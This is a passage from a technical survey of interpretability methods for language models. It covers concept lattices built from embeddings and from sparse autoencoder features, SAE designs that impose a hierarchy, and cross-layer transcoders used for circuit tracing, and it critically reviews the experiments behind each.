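The soft version still has a boundary, but in a different place. Raising $\delta$ removes crosses, which according to Xiong typically gives a coarser lattice. It can also give a finer one, because removing one cross from each row and column of a full square table leaves a contranominal scale.

Any such table yields a complete lattice, and Xiong says in the appendix that the existence theorem is a standard result once the table is fixed. The hypothesis therefore has empirical content only if the table is correct, meaning that each half-space picks out the nouns that have its attribute.

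### When the thresholds can disappear

Xiong shows that the thresholds are sometimes unnecessary. Let $D$ be the matrix whose rows are the attribute directions, and $\tau$ the list of thresholds. If some vector $c$ satisfies $Dc = \tau$, then

$$v \cdot d_m - \tau_m = (v - c) \cdot d_m$$

for every attribute. Subtracting $c$ from every noun's vector makes all the boundaries pass through the origin and leaves every cross where it was. Xiong calls this the canonical form.

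A suitable $c$ exists for any thresholds if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many dimensions as attributes. If the directions are not independent, a suitable $c$ may not exist, even for two attributes. For example, if "active by day" has direction $d$ and "active by night" has direction $-d$, both with threshold 1, then animals that score between −1 and 1 along $d$ are neither. Removing both thresholds would require $c \cdot d = 1$ and $-c \cdot d = 1$, which is impossible.

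If the directions are independent, every combination of scores occurs at some point in the space. For example, some point counts as "lives in the sea" but not as "lives in water". An implication such as "everything that lives in the sea lives in water" can therefore only come from where the model places the chosen nouns. The lattice depends on the choice of nouns, just as the consent lattice depended on the choice of scenarios.

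### How well the embeddings match the labels

Xiong built five tables from WordNet, three about physical things and two about abstract ones. WordNet has no list of attributes, so Xiong had OpenAI's GPT-4o propose them and fill in every cell, and treated the result as correct. The embeddings came from Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral, three open models with seven or eight billion parameters.

The scores below are F1 percentages, which combine the share of predicted crosses that are right with the share of true crosses that the method finds. The attribute scores measure how well the half-spaces recover GPT-4o's table, and the order scores measure how well Xiong's method predicts which nouns WordNet places below which others.

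| Domain | Nouns | Attributes | Attribute F1 (Llama / Gemma / Mistral) | Order F1 (Llama / Gemma / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 7,342 | 100 | 82.5 / 83.2 / 81.8 | 77.1 / 75.1 / 72.1 |
| Plants | 7,704 | 145 | 82.4 / 83.2 / 81.7 | 70.4 / 71.4 / 57.1 |
| Food | 2,506 | 184 | 80.1 / 80.0 / 78.2 | 75.4 / 75.6 / 62.0 |
| Events | 1,009 | 60 | 71.5 / 71.4 / 69.7 | 68.3 / 65.6 / 61.8 |
| Cognition | 2,802 | 107 | 75.0 / 75.4 / 74.1 | 69.6 / 66.4 / 61.1 |

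Random directions scored about 45–50 on the attributes, and a simpler method based on averages scored 50–68. The embeddings clearly contain information about these attributes that can be extracted using a single direction.

A score of 83 may not be good enough for a lattice, because errors accumulate when a concept has several attributes. If each cell were right 83% of the time and the errors were independent, all five cells of a five-attribute description would be right for about 39% of nouns. The most direct test of the hypothesis would be to compare the whole lattice from the recovered table with the one from GPT-4o's table, but none of the experiments does this.

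The labels are also a weak point because they come from another language model. Both models learned from much of the same kind of text, and a high score means that the embeddings of one match the answers of the other, so a shared misconception would count as a success. The nouns are also closely related. If Xiong split them into training and test sets at random, one breed of sheepdog could easily be in the training set and another in the test set. A direction could then score well by separating sheepdogs from other nouns, without tracking the attribute.

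### The gap between physical and abstract concepts

All three models recovered attributes less well for events and cognition than for animals, plants and food. Llama and Gemma also had lower order scores for events and cognition, but Mistral's lowest order score was on plants. Xiong conjectures that physical concepts depend on things people can perceive, such as shape and movement, while abstract ones depend on more complicated or situational attributes that models encode less directly.

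Part of the gap could come from sample size, since the events table has only 1,009 nouns and each direction is therefore estimated from fewer examples. Sample size can't explain the whole gap, because the cognition table is slightly larger than the food table and its attribute scores are still four to five points lower. GPT-4o may also have labelled the abstract attributes less consistently, in which case even perfect embeddings would score lower.

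Xiong then compared Llama 3 models from 3 to 70 billion parameters. Larger models did modestly better on the physical domains and much better on the abstract ones. Xiong takes this to mean that larger models devote more of their capacity to abstract structure. The results would look much the same if larger models just labelled abstract nouns more like GPT-4o does, and human labels would be needed to distinguish the two explanations.

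Harm and consent belong on the abstract side of this divide, and they raise a difficulty that even "event" nouns mostly avoid, because whether they apply depends on context. An owl has feathers in any sentence, but a surgery may or may not have the patient's consent, and you can't tell which from the word "surgery" alone. An auditor would need to use scenarios as the objects, with a vector for each whole description. Xiong argues that the framework applies to any objects with labelled attributes. That is true of the mathematics, but the experiments cover only nouns out of context.

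### A score for inclusion

To predict which concept lies below which, Xiong first gives each concept $C$ a profile $\pi_C$, the list of its average scores along all the attribute directions, and scales each profile to length 1. The soft inclusion score for "A is a kind of B" is then

$$\text{Inclusion}(A \sqsubseteq B) = \frac{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))\,\sigma(\pi_A(m))}{\sum_m \phi(\pi_B(m))}, \qquad \phi(x) = \ln(1+e^x).$$

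The score for A as a kind of B is a weighted average of how strongly A shows each attribute, with weights meant to make the attributes prominent in B count most. An eagle should score well as a kind of bird because it has the attributes prominent in birds, while a bird should score lower as a kind of eagle because many birds don't hunt.

The scaling undermines this. In a profile of length 1 with 100 attributes, a typical entry is about 0.1 or −0.1. The weight $\phi$ is then 0.74 for an attribute that B has and 0.64 for one that B lacks, so the attributes that define B count only about 15% more than the others. The values of $\sigma$ also fall in a narrow range, and every score is between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. Even "a bird is a bird" scores only about 0.5. The scores can still rank candidates usefully, but the published formula doesn't give anything close to a degree of inclusion from 0 to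 1.

Xiong's method reached an F1 of 77 for animals with Llama and beat the method based on averages in every case except Mistral on plants, where it scored 57.1 against 60.5. Xiong concludes that the embeddings admit a partial order, but the test doesn't measure everything a partial order requires. A partial order must be transitive, so if terriers are dogs and dogs are mammals, terriers must be mammals. F1 scores each pair separately, so a method could score 77 and still violate transitivity many times.

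### Combining two concepts

As in formal concept analysis, Xiong defines the meet of two concepts as the region that satisfies all the attributes of both, $R(Y_A \cup Y_B)$. The soft version, however, combines the two profiles by giving the meet the lower of the two scores for each attribute and the join the higher.

These two rules, which use the minimum for meets and the maximum for joins, are reversed. In the consent lattice, the meet of informed agreement and agreement free of pressure was valid consent, and their join was plain agreement. If a profile has a 1 for each attribute present and a 0 for each one absent, the minimum keeps only the attributes both profiles share, which gives plain agreement, and the maximum keeps every attribute found in either, which gives valid consent. An auditor who used the minimum to find the meet of these two concepts would get plain agreement, which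 also describes a patient who signed under threat.

The mix-up probably comes from confusing extents with intents. The minimum is right for a single object, because the object belongs to the overlap of two regions only as much as it belongs to the one it fits less well. But a profile lists attributes, and a more specific concept has more of them.

The reported results don't show whether the experiments contain the same error. Xiong lists the top ten terms for the joins and meets of several pairs of nouns. The joins are mostly general terms and the meets mostly specific ones, as they should be, so the code may apply the rules the other way round. For dog and wolf, the join list includes "predator" and "mammal", and the meet list includes "terrier" and "beagle".

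However, specific terms are not necessarily common subconcepts. The meet list for horse and zebra includes "pony", "foal" and "horse" itself. A common subconcept of the two would contain only animals that are both horses and zebras, and there are none apart from hybrids. A pony is always a horse and never a zebra. "Foal" can mean a young horse or a young zebra, so it overlaps with both concepts but is not a subconcept of either.

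"Pony" could be correct for the table but wrong about animals. If no column of the table separates horses from zebras, a pony has every attribute that a zebra has, and the lattice puts it below both. The error would then come from the choice of attributes. The twenty most common animal attributes in Xiong's data include eating grasses, walking on the ground and living in groups, and none of them obviously distinguishes horses from zebras. For dog and wolf, the terms in the meet list are kinds of dog, which suggests that the method may be finding neighbours of one word instead of combining two.

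Xiong also ran a larger test, with 200 pairs of concepts from each domain that share at least one descendant and one ancestor in WordNet. The method ranked the correct meets and joins higher than the baselines did. But the animal data have 7,473 links from nouns to more general nouns, and a tree with the same number of nouns would have 7,341, so nearly every animal has only one parent. In a tree, two nouns share a descendant only if one lies above the other, as "mammal" lies above "dog", and their meet is then the lower noun. Most of the 200 animal pairs were probably of this kind, so they barely test whether the model can combine two independent concepts. Consent is a harder case because it combines two such concepts, information and freedom from pressure.

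### Hierarchy without composition

Even if the embeddings reflect a hierarchy, the model did not necessarily build it from simpler concepts, and related work on the geometry of embeddings shows why.

Xiong builds on *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Park, Choe and colleagues predicted that a specific concept's vector should equal its parent's vector plus a refinement at right angles to the parent's vector. "Bird", for example, would be "animal" plus whatever distinguishes birds from other animals. They found support for this in Gemma and Llama 3.

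Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found the same right angles where there was no hierarchy to explain them. The pattern appeared for categories filled with random, unrelated objects, and between joy and sadness, which one might expect to point in opposite directions. It also appeared when they replaced Gemma's trained output vectors with random ones. The method first applies whitening, which evens out how much the vocabulary's vectors vary in each direction and pushes them toward right angles. Gemma 2B also has 2,048 dimensions, and two random vectors in a space that large are nearly perpendicular anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02.

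In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) found that pairing concepts with the wrong parents shifted the angles clearly away from 90 degrees, so the pattern for true parents does contain some information about the hierarchy. They explain it more simply, by how often words appear near each other in text. Words appear together less often the farther apart they are in WordNet, with a roughly exponential falloff. From this alone, they derived that the main axes of variation should separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In their example, one axis separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this broad-to-fine order in Gemma 2B's output vectors and also in word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector based on co-occurrence.

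Word2vec has no stack of layers in which simple features could combine into complex ones. If its embeddings show the same hierarchy as a language model's, the hierarchy can't be evidence that the language model composed its concepts layer by layer.

Golechha and colleagues' criticism applies less directly to Xiong, who fits a direction to each attribute and finds that random directions do no better than chance. Co-occurrence is harder to rule out as an explanation. "Hawk" and "hunt" often occur in the same passages, and that alone might make "can hunt" readable from the vector for "hawk". Xiong compares the procedure only with random directions and averages. Running it on word2vec vectors would show how much of the score of 83 requires a language model.

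Xiong's vectors also all come from the last hidden state, so the results don't cover earlier layers. Repeating the measurement at every layer would show where "can hunt" first becomes readable, but not which earlier features produced it. Xiong suggests intervening on a model's activations by pushing them toward the meet of two attributes to enforce both at once, but reports no experiment that tries this.

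## Building the lattice from a model's own sparse features

The attributes in Xiong's tables, such as "can hunt", came from outside the model under study. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can instead supply attributes from the model itself. Each input is an object, each SAE feature is an attribute, and a cross marks each feature that is active on an input. Building such a table requires no labels, but evaluating it does. Zhang and colleagues built tables of this kind and compared the resulting concepts with human ones.

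### What a dictionary can tell apart

Let $N_i$ be the set of inputs on which feature $i$ is active. Wille's two derivation operators, which translate between objects and attributes, then become

$$f(A) = \{i : A \subseteq N_i\}, \qquad g(M) = \bigcap_{i \in M} N_i.$$

Here $A$ is a set of inputs and $M$ a set of features. The two maps satisfy

$$A \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(A),$$

because both sides mean that every feature in $M$ is active on every input in $A$. Mathematicians call such a pair of maps a Galois connection.

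For a human concept $C$, the closure $g(f(C))$ is the smallest set of texts that contains $C$ and can be selected by requiring certain features to be active. Suppose the only features that all texts about valid consent activate are one for agreement and one for signatures. The closure then contains every text that activates both, including one about a patient who signs under threat. No set of required features from this dictionary selects all the valid cases without also selecting that text.

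The model itself may still distinguish the two cases. On Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes, a linear classifier trained on the raw embeddings reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best combinations of SAE features reached 0.897 for Top-K SAEs and 0.752 for ReLU SAEs. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained with labels and evaluated on its own training data. Even so, an SAE can lose distinctions that are easy to read from the original activations.

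Zhang and colleagues' condition for a single ReLU feature was that the convex hulls of the concept $C$ and the remaining data $D$ share no point. They also found the condition for several features together, if one could choose them freely. For a finite dataset, it is

$$\text{Conv}(C) \cap D = \varnothing,$$

where Conv is the convex hull. A half-space that contains all of $C$ also contains everything between its members, so no combination of features can exclude an outsider that lies inside the hull of $C$. Outsiders beyond the hull are no obstacle, because each can have its own boundary. A concept whose members surround some outsiders fails both conditions. "Harm other than surgery" would be one if the surgeries lay in the middle of the other harms.

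In a test with eight separate clusters of points in a plane, one ReLU feature could perfectly pick out a cluster at the edge. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single feature reached an F1 of 0.405, and seven features together reached 0.887.

In a Top-K SAE, a feature is active only if its score is also among the $k$ highest. Take three features with scores $1$, $x+2$ and $2-x$, and let $k=2$. The first is active at $x=-2$ and at $x=2$ but not at $x=0$, where the other two score higher, so its region has two separate pieces. This flexibility can help. For example, three Top-K features reached 0.958 on the surrounded cluster. But at most $k$ features can be active on any input, so any set of more than $k$ features has an empty joint region.

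### A hierarchy that the labels do not contain

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues used twelve partly overlapping clusters, none of which contained another. For each cluster, they found the features active on all of its training points and checked which other clusters lay inside the joint region of those features.

With about two active features per input, most clusters were indistinguishable from some other cluster. With about 64, roughly three quarters of the clusters had a region that contained no other whole cluster. A hierarchy still appeared, in which an inner cluster's region covered 92–95% of its neighbour farther out, while that neighbour's region covered only 70–73% of the inner cluster.

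A likely reason is that a half-space is bounded on only one side. If it contains a cluster near the centre of the data, it also contains whatever lies farther out in that direction, but it can easily contain an outer cluster without the rest. So if a lattice placed fraud below harm, an auditor would need to check that this wasn't just because fraud was farther from the centre.

The false hierarchy also led to wrong names. When a cluster's region contained all of another cluster, the combination of features chosen for the containing cluster usually fitted a different cluster better (83% of the time for ReLU and 80% for Top-K). This happened less than 5% of the time for clusters at the bottom of the hierarchy.

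### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues used spelling to test a language model because it provides concepts with exact labels and a known hierarchy. For example, every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". They took all 168,964 tokens in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma-2-2B that consist only of English letters, put each one after two examples of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded the residual stream after layer 12. A linear probe predicted the first letter from these vectors with 95.8% accuracy. They examined 36 SAEs, half ReLU and half Top-K, each with 4,000 to 65,000 features.

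Textbook formal concept analysis failed because hardly any feature is active on every token of a letter, so the exact closure of almost every concept was the whole table. Accepting features active on at least 70% of a letter's tokens caused the opposite problem. Each feature missed a different part of the letter, so their intersection lost much of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore represented each concept by a single node, the smallest feature active on at least 70% of the concept's tokens. This keeps most of the concept but gives up the closure and its guarantees.

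Only 5% of the letter nodes matched their letter, meaning that at least 70% of the node's tokens started with it. The most common kind of node contained almost all the tokens that start with its letter but was 2.7 times as large as that set. For example, the node for "b" also included "getBean" and "listBox". Tokens with the letter in second place were heavily overrepresented, so these features seem to respond to something like "this letter near the start".

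The usual check of a feature's label would have hidden the mismatch. A rule for the "b" node had an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out sample with fixed numbers of tokens from each group, but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, where the extra tokens appeared in their true proportions.

The results for the hierarchy were no better. Zhang and colleagues counted the outcomes for 58,104 nested pairs of concepts, 1,614 in each SAE. As a control, they replaced two-letter prefixes with random subsets of the same size from the same letter.

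| What happened to the two nodes | All pairs | Prefix within its letter | Random subset of the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller concept strictly inside the larger | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Both concepts shared one node | 39.4% | 38.2% | 64.1% |
| Order reversed | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Neither inside the other | 29.3% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
| Larger concept had no usable node | 30.1% | 34.3% | 34.3% |

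The 0.8% is less informative than it looks, since random subsets scored even lower. A concept without a feature of its own shares the node of the larger concept. The fourth row is better evidence that the SAEs organise these tokens differently from people. Random subsets of a letter's tokens almost never moved outside the letter's node, but more than a quarter of the prefixes did.

The prefix "tw" shows why. If a feature responds to a letter near the start, "tw" belongs under both "t" and "w". In one SAE, "tw" ended up under "w" and not "t" because the node for "w" was smaller. Something similar happened with meanings. Lists of words such as weekdays often had their own features, but when a list was paired with the group it belongs to, such as weekdays with time, neither node was inside the other in 60% of pairs, compared with 13% for random subsets.

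These results don't show how well an SAE represents harm or consent. Apart from 16 short word lists, the labels all concern spelling, and the inputs are single tokens, whereas consent can depend on several sentences. The 5% figure could be too pessimistic for values, because a harm feature may be more useful to a model than one that means exactly "starts with b". But the letters had exact labels, which exposed the extra tokens. A harm feature with as many extra cases would be harder to catch, because people disagree about which cases count as harm.

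### Concepts found by starting from the features

One can also start with the features and ask whether people would recognise the order among them. For each feature, Zhang and colleagues found the smallest other feature that contained at least 70% of its tokens. For example, the features for Reuters and CNN both fell under one for news media. A language model then wrote a short rule for each feature and applied the rules to new tokens. A pair passed if the broader feature's rule accepted the narrower feature's tokens and the narrower feature's rule rejected the rest.

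When the broader feature was active on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of 40 pairs passed the test, meaning that the narrower feature was a kind of the broader one. When it was active on more than 10%, only 3% of 37 pairs passed. But 87% of the features that lay under another feature lay under one active on more than 10% of tokens. Most of the order in this lattice therefore does not reflect meaning, though the small part where the broader feature is rarely active is fairly reliable.

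Zhang and colleagues examined the meets of 120 pairs of features that were active together at least five times as often as chance would predict. For 31% of the pairs, a simple rule described the shared tokens with an F1 above 0.7, although almost none of these meets matched an existing feature. One pair combined a feature for forms of "add" with a feature for verbs of arranging and sorting, and their meet was a clean set of words for adding, inserting and deleting. Six meets had no pattern that the language model could describe, even though some of those pairs were active together 18 times as often as chance would predict.

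The same test worked far less well for differences, the tokens on which one feature is active and the other is not. Simple rules fitted only 1–4% of them. "Injury without valid consent" has this form, which the lattice of the consent table also couldn't express. If value features behave like these lexical ones, a case that matters a lot to an auditor will rarely have a readable description built from two features.

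### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is one of two well-known ways that training an SAE can break up a concept. A larger dictionary replaces a broad feature with several narrow ones. *Tree SAE* gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with none for punctuation in general.

In principle, the join of the narrow features should restore the broad one, but it was far too broad when Zhang and colleagues tried this with one of the 65,000-feature SAEs. The region that represented a letter in a 4,000-feature SAE had split into a median of 579 fragments, which covered 75% of it. The smallest feature containing nearly all of the fragments' tokens was about 11 times as large as the fragments combined. The join in the consent table had the same problem when it took in an unrelated assault.

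The other way is feature absorption. For example, a feature for India may activate in place of the one for Asia. The specific concept (India) is usually treated as a child of the broad one (Asia).

Zhang and colleagues found a different pattern in one Top-K SAE, where the main feature for "s" was inactive on 682 test tokens that start with "s". On 306 of them, a single other feature carried the first-letter information. That feature was active on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which started with "s". The rest mostly had "st" somewhere else, as in "estanding" and "RestController". So the two features stood for overlapping concepts, roughly "s near the start" and "st anywhere", and neither concept was a subset of the other.

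Across all the SAEs, 99.99% of 7,067 absorbing features were incomparable with the broad feature they replaced, meaning that neither region lay inside the other. This is weaker evidence for overlap than it seems, because the usual account also predicts it. An India feature that is active only where the Asia feature is inactive would be incomparable with the Asia feature too. In the SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the absorbing features' tokens didn't start with the letter, which is better evidence for overlap.

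Suppose a harm feature is inactive on text about botched operations because a surgery feature has taken its place. An auditor who searched the concepts below harm in the lattice would miss the surgery feature, because surgery isn't a kind of harm. Searching for features that overlap with harm would be more likely to find it.

The Top-K SAEs also show that a feature can have a positive score where the table has a blank cell. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only 20 active features per token, the broad feature had a positive score on 85–96% of the tokens where a narrower feature was active without it. It was inactive on those tokens only because at least 20 other features scored higher.

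In Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features, allowing more features to be active at once made the broad feature more likely to be active when a narrower one was. The chance rose from 41% with 40 active features to 91% with 160 and 99% with 640. But with 640, the broad feature for one letter typically covered at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. The same model can therefore look flat, hierarchical or muddled depending on how many active features researchers allow.

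### Dictionaries built to hold a hierarchy

Several groups have tried to prevent these problems by building a hierarchy into the SAE. The mildest change is the Matryoshka SAE, which has a small dictionary inside a larger one. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activations without the features outside it. Broad features are useful in the small dictionary, where they have to cover all their cases because the narrow features aren't available. But the SAE doesn't link narrow features to broad ones, so researchers have to infer each narrow feature's parent afterwards from which features are active together.

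*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a stronger design. Each feature of a top-level SAE has its own small SAE, which runs only when that feature is active and contributes at most one child feature. The design follows the parent-plus-refinement pattern that Park, Choe and colleagues had predicted. It reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations better than an ordinary Top-K SAE, with little extra compute. One top-level feature for marriage had children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

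*Tree SAE* puts the hierarchy inside a single dictionary. Each feature $i$ has at most one parent $p$, and its activation becomes

$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if } f_p^*(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

so a child can never be active without its parent. During training, the SAE regularly moves children that have stopped being active to parents that need more of them. Many features still end up never active, which the paper lists as a limitation. The feature forest of Yifan Luo and colleagues instead trains several SAEs of different sizes and learns the links between them, again with one parent per child.

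A gate like the one in the formula guarantees that a child's cases lie inside its parent's, so finding this inclusion afterwards proves nothing. *Tree SAE* gives an example from GPT-2 in which a feature for times such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a feature for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. Party politics would count as a kind of time if inclusion were the only test. The paper therefore also requires the directions of both parent and child to line up with the child concept's direction, as estimated by a linear probe. More parent-child pairs met both conditions in the tree than in Matryoshka SAEs.

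Imposed hierarchies have done less well in independent tests. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compared six types of SAE on image embeddings. The architecture of Muchane and colleagues kept parent features active with their children, as designed, but the children were almost never more specific than their parents. This result may not carry over to text, where Muchane and colleagues found sensible families of features.

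Most of the other hierarchies had only two levels. Grandien and colleagues also found a "soft" absorption that a table of crosses can't record, in which a parent stays active but gets weaker as its child gets stronger. One hierarchy placed swimming pools and billiard tables under the concept "pool", apparently because the image model had learned from captions.

### Why a tree is not enough

Even a perfect tree couldn't represent the consent lattice, because each feature in a tree has only one parent. Valid consent lies below both informed agreement and agreement free of pressure, and neither of those lies below the other. If consent is placed under informed agreement, the gate still lets the consent feature be active for a patient who signs under threat, and the tree has no link between consent and freedom from pressure. Adding a second copy of consent under the other parent wouldn't fix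 this, because neither copy would depend on both conditions.

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) built an SAE in which a feature can have any number of parents. Their method compares whole sets of candidate parents instead of adding links one at a time. A set qualifies if all its members are active on most of the inputs that activate the child, if their combined contribution to the reconstruction resembles the child's, and if the child still improves the reconstruction beyond what its parents provide. The resulting graph guides further training, and the cycle repeats.

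They first tested it on artificial data with 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. The new SAE found every parent set exactly. *Tree SAE* and the feature forest each got two of the eight one-parent sets right and none of the two-parent sets, because a tree allows each feature at most one parent. On Gemma-2-2B, most features had no parent, but 23.55% of those with parents had more than one.

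One of these features responds to mentions of the appellant in a lawsuit. Its three parents respond to appeals in court, to forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to the parties in litigation. All three parents were active on 91% of the tokens where the child was active, and the child was active on 99% of the tokens where all three parents were. The child was therefore very nearly the meet of its parents on this text.

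Shen and colleagues also measured how reliable the links were. The table below includes results from a test in which a language model judged whether each link made sense. The last column gives the share of links that passed this test and two numerical tests, which checked that the link held on new data and that the child added something of its own.

| Dictionary | One-parent links judged sensible | Multi-parent links judged sensible | Links passing all three tests |
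|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' SAE | 76.9% | 75.0% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAE, links found afterwards | 69.1% | 58.3% | 40.6% |
| Feature forest | 56.9% | n/a | 51.1% |
| Matryoshka SAE, links found afterwards | 30.4% | 35.0% | 25.4% |
| *Tree SAE* | 23.3% | n/a | 18.8% |

The two numerical tests resemble the criteria that Shen and colleagues built into training, so the judgements of meaning are the fairer comparison. On those judgements, an ordinary SAE with a careful search for parents after training came second, ahead of every dictionary with a built-in tree. Much of the benefit may therefore come from searching well. *Tree SAE* came last here but did best in its own paper's tests, so the ranking depends on who designs the comparison.

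All of these methods assume that the SAE finds the right features. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 simple ReLU SAEs on artificial data with 256 known features in 64 dimensions, some of them nested. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered all the features, and a typical true feature had no close match. The ordinary SAE in Shen and colleagues' artificial test recovered all 24 of its features, so the outcome depends on the setting. Plascencia's setting was crowded, with about eight features active at once. For that many, Garg and colleagues' $k^2 \log m$ comes to roughly 350 dimensions, ignoring constants, which is far more than 64. A lattice built on such a dictionary would be well defined but have the wrong columns.

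Calling one feature the "parent" of another can also suggest that the first helps produce the second, which none of these graphs show. The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 each read the activations of a single layer, and features within a layer can't produce one another. The gate in *Tree SAE* is part of the SAE, not the language model. Finding out whether a feature for appeals helps produce one for appellants requires tracing the model's computation from one layer to the next.

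## How cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs trace features through layers

Researchers use circuit tracing to look for the features that make another feature active, a causal relation that a lattice doesn't show. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method that most current tools build on. They train a sparse, more readable copy of a model's MLPs, then calculate how much each feature in the copy contributes to later features on one prompt.

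### Why SAEs do not show how features interact

Training an SAE at every layer gives features for each layer, but the connections between them are hard to measure because an MLP lies between one layer's features and the next, and a feature's effect on an MLP depends on which other features are active. For example, no single weight describes how agreement affects consent in the consent neuron from the first section, ReLU(agreement + information + freedom − 2). When all three inputs are 1, lowering agreement slightly lowers the output by the same amount. When only agreement is 1, the sum is −1, so the output is already zero and lowering agreement doesn't change it.

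Researchers can switch features off one at a time and measure what changes, but this requires a separate run of the model for every feature. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *circuit-tracer* that gradient-based estimates are faster but less accurate.

A transcoder has an encoder and a decoder like a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it replaces the nonlinear step instead of describing the activations on one side of it. A feature's encoder vector determines what activates it, and its decoder vector is what it adds to the residual stream. The direct weight from one feature to a later one is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second's encoder vector. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters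 and found them at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

### The cross-layer transcoder

When each layer has its own transcoder, the same feature tends to appear many times. In many models, the residual stream's vectors get longer with depth, so information from an early layer becomes relatively weaker unless later layers amplify it. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features.

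A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can replace such a chain with one feature, because each feature can write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. This makes graphs much shorter but can hide steps in the original model's computation.

For one token, let $x^\ell$ be the residual stream that layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^\ell$ the output of its MLP. The encoder computes the feature activations

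$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\big),$$

where JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The CLT's estimate of the MLP output adds up contributions from this layer and every earlier one:

$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

In a ten-layer model, a feature in layer 3 has eight decoder vectors, one for each of layers 3 to 10, so it can add something different at each layer.

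Training minimises the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell} \big\lVert \hat{y}^{\,\ell} - y^\ell \big\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell} \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^\ell\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error over all layers. The second term penalises active features, with $\lambda$ and $c$ as constants that researchers choose. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the SAE penalty, which is based on total activation strength. The factor $\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert$ is the combined length of all the feature's decoder vectors. Without it, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the feature's activations and lengthening its decoder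 vectors to compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on two models, a small 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 36 layers, and found that reconstruction errors were largest in the middle layers. Their CLT drops the sparsity penalty and keeps the 360 highest-scoring features for each token across all layers. On average, it used about 14 features in layer 16 and fewer than one in the last layer. Overall, it left 27.1% of the variance unexplained, compared with 32.2% for a JumpReLU version that used 452 features per token. But in layers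 15 to 19, roughly 40% or more was still unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues found abstract features mainly in the middle layers of their own models, so the concepts an auditor cares about may be in the layers that CLTs reconstruct least accurately.

### Turning the model into a sum

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model that can run on its own. Its errors accumulate because each layer receives input that earlier errors have distorted. Ameisen and colleagues tested the research model's replacement on tokens that the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, and it chose the same token about half the time. This widely quoted 50% applies to the research model's 10-million-feature CLT, not Haiku's 30-million-feature CLT, and it excludes the easiest tokens.

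To study a particular prompt, researchers build a closer approximation of the original model, called the local replacement model. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the cross-layer transcoder's (CLT's) reconstruction of it. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original model's run on the prompt. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and outputs exactly. This would be true even with a badly trained CLT, because larger error terms would make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the CLT has found the right mechanism.

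Freezing these parts makes the interactions between features linear. An attention head computes how much each token should draw on each earlier one, then adds up information from those tokens in those proportions. Computing the proportions is nonlinear, but once they are fixed, the head only takes a weighted sum. Normalisation divides a vector by a measure of its size, which freezing turns into a constant. The transcoder features have already replaced the MLPs, so the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold.

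The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is the source's activation times an effective weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t \cdot \big(J_\ell\, d_s^{\,\ell}\big)$$

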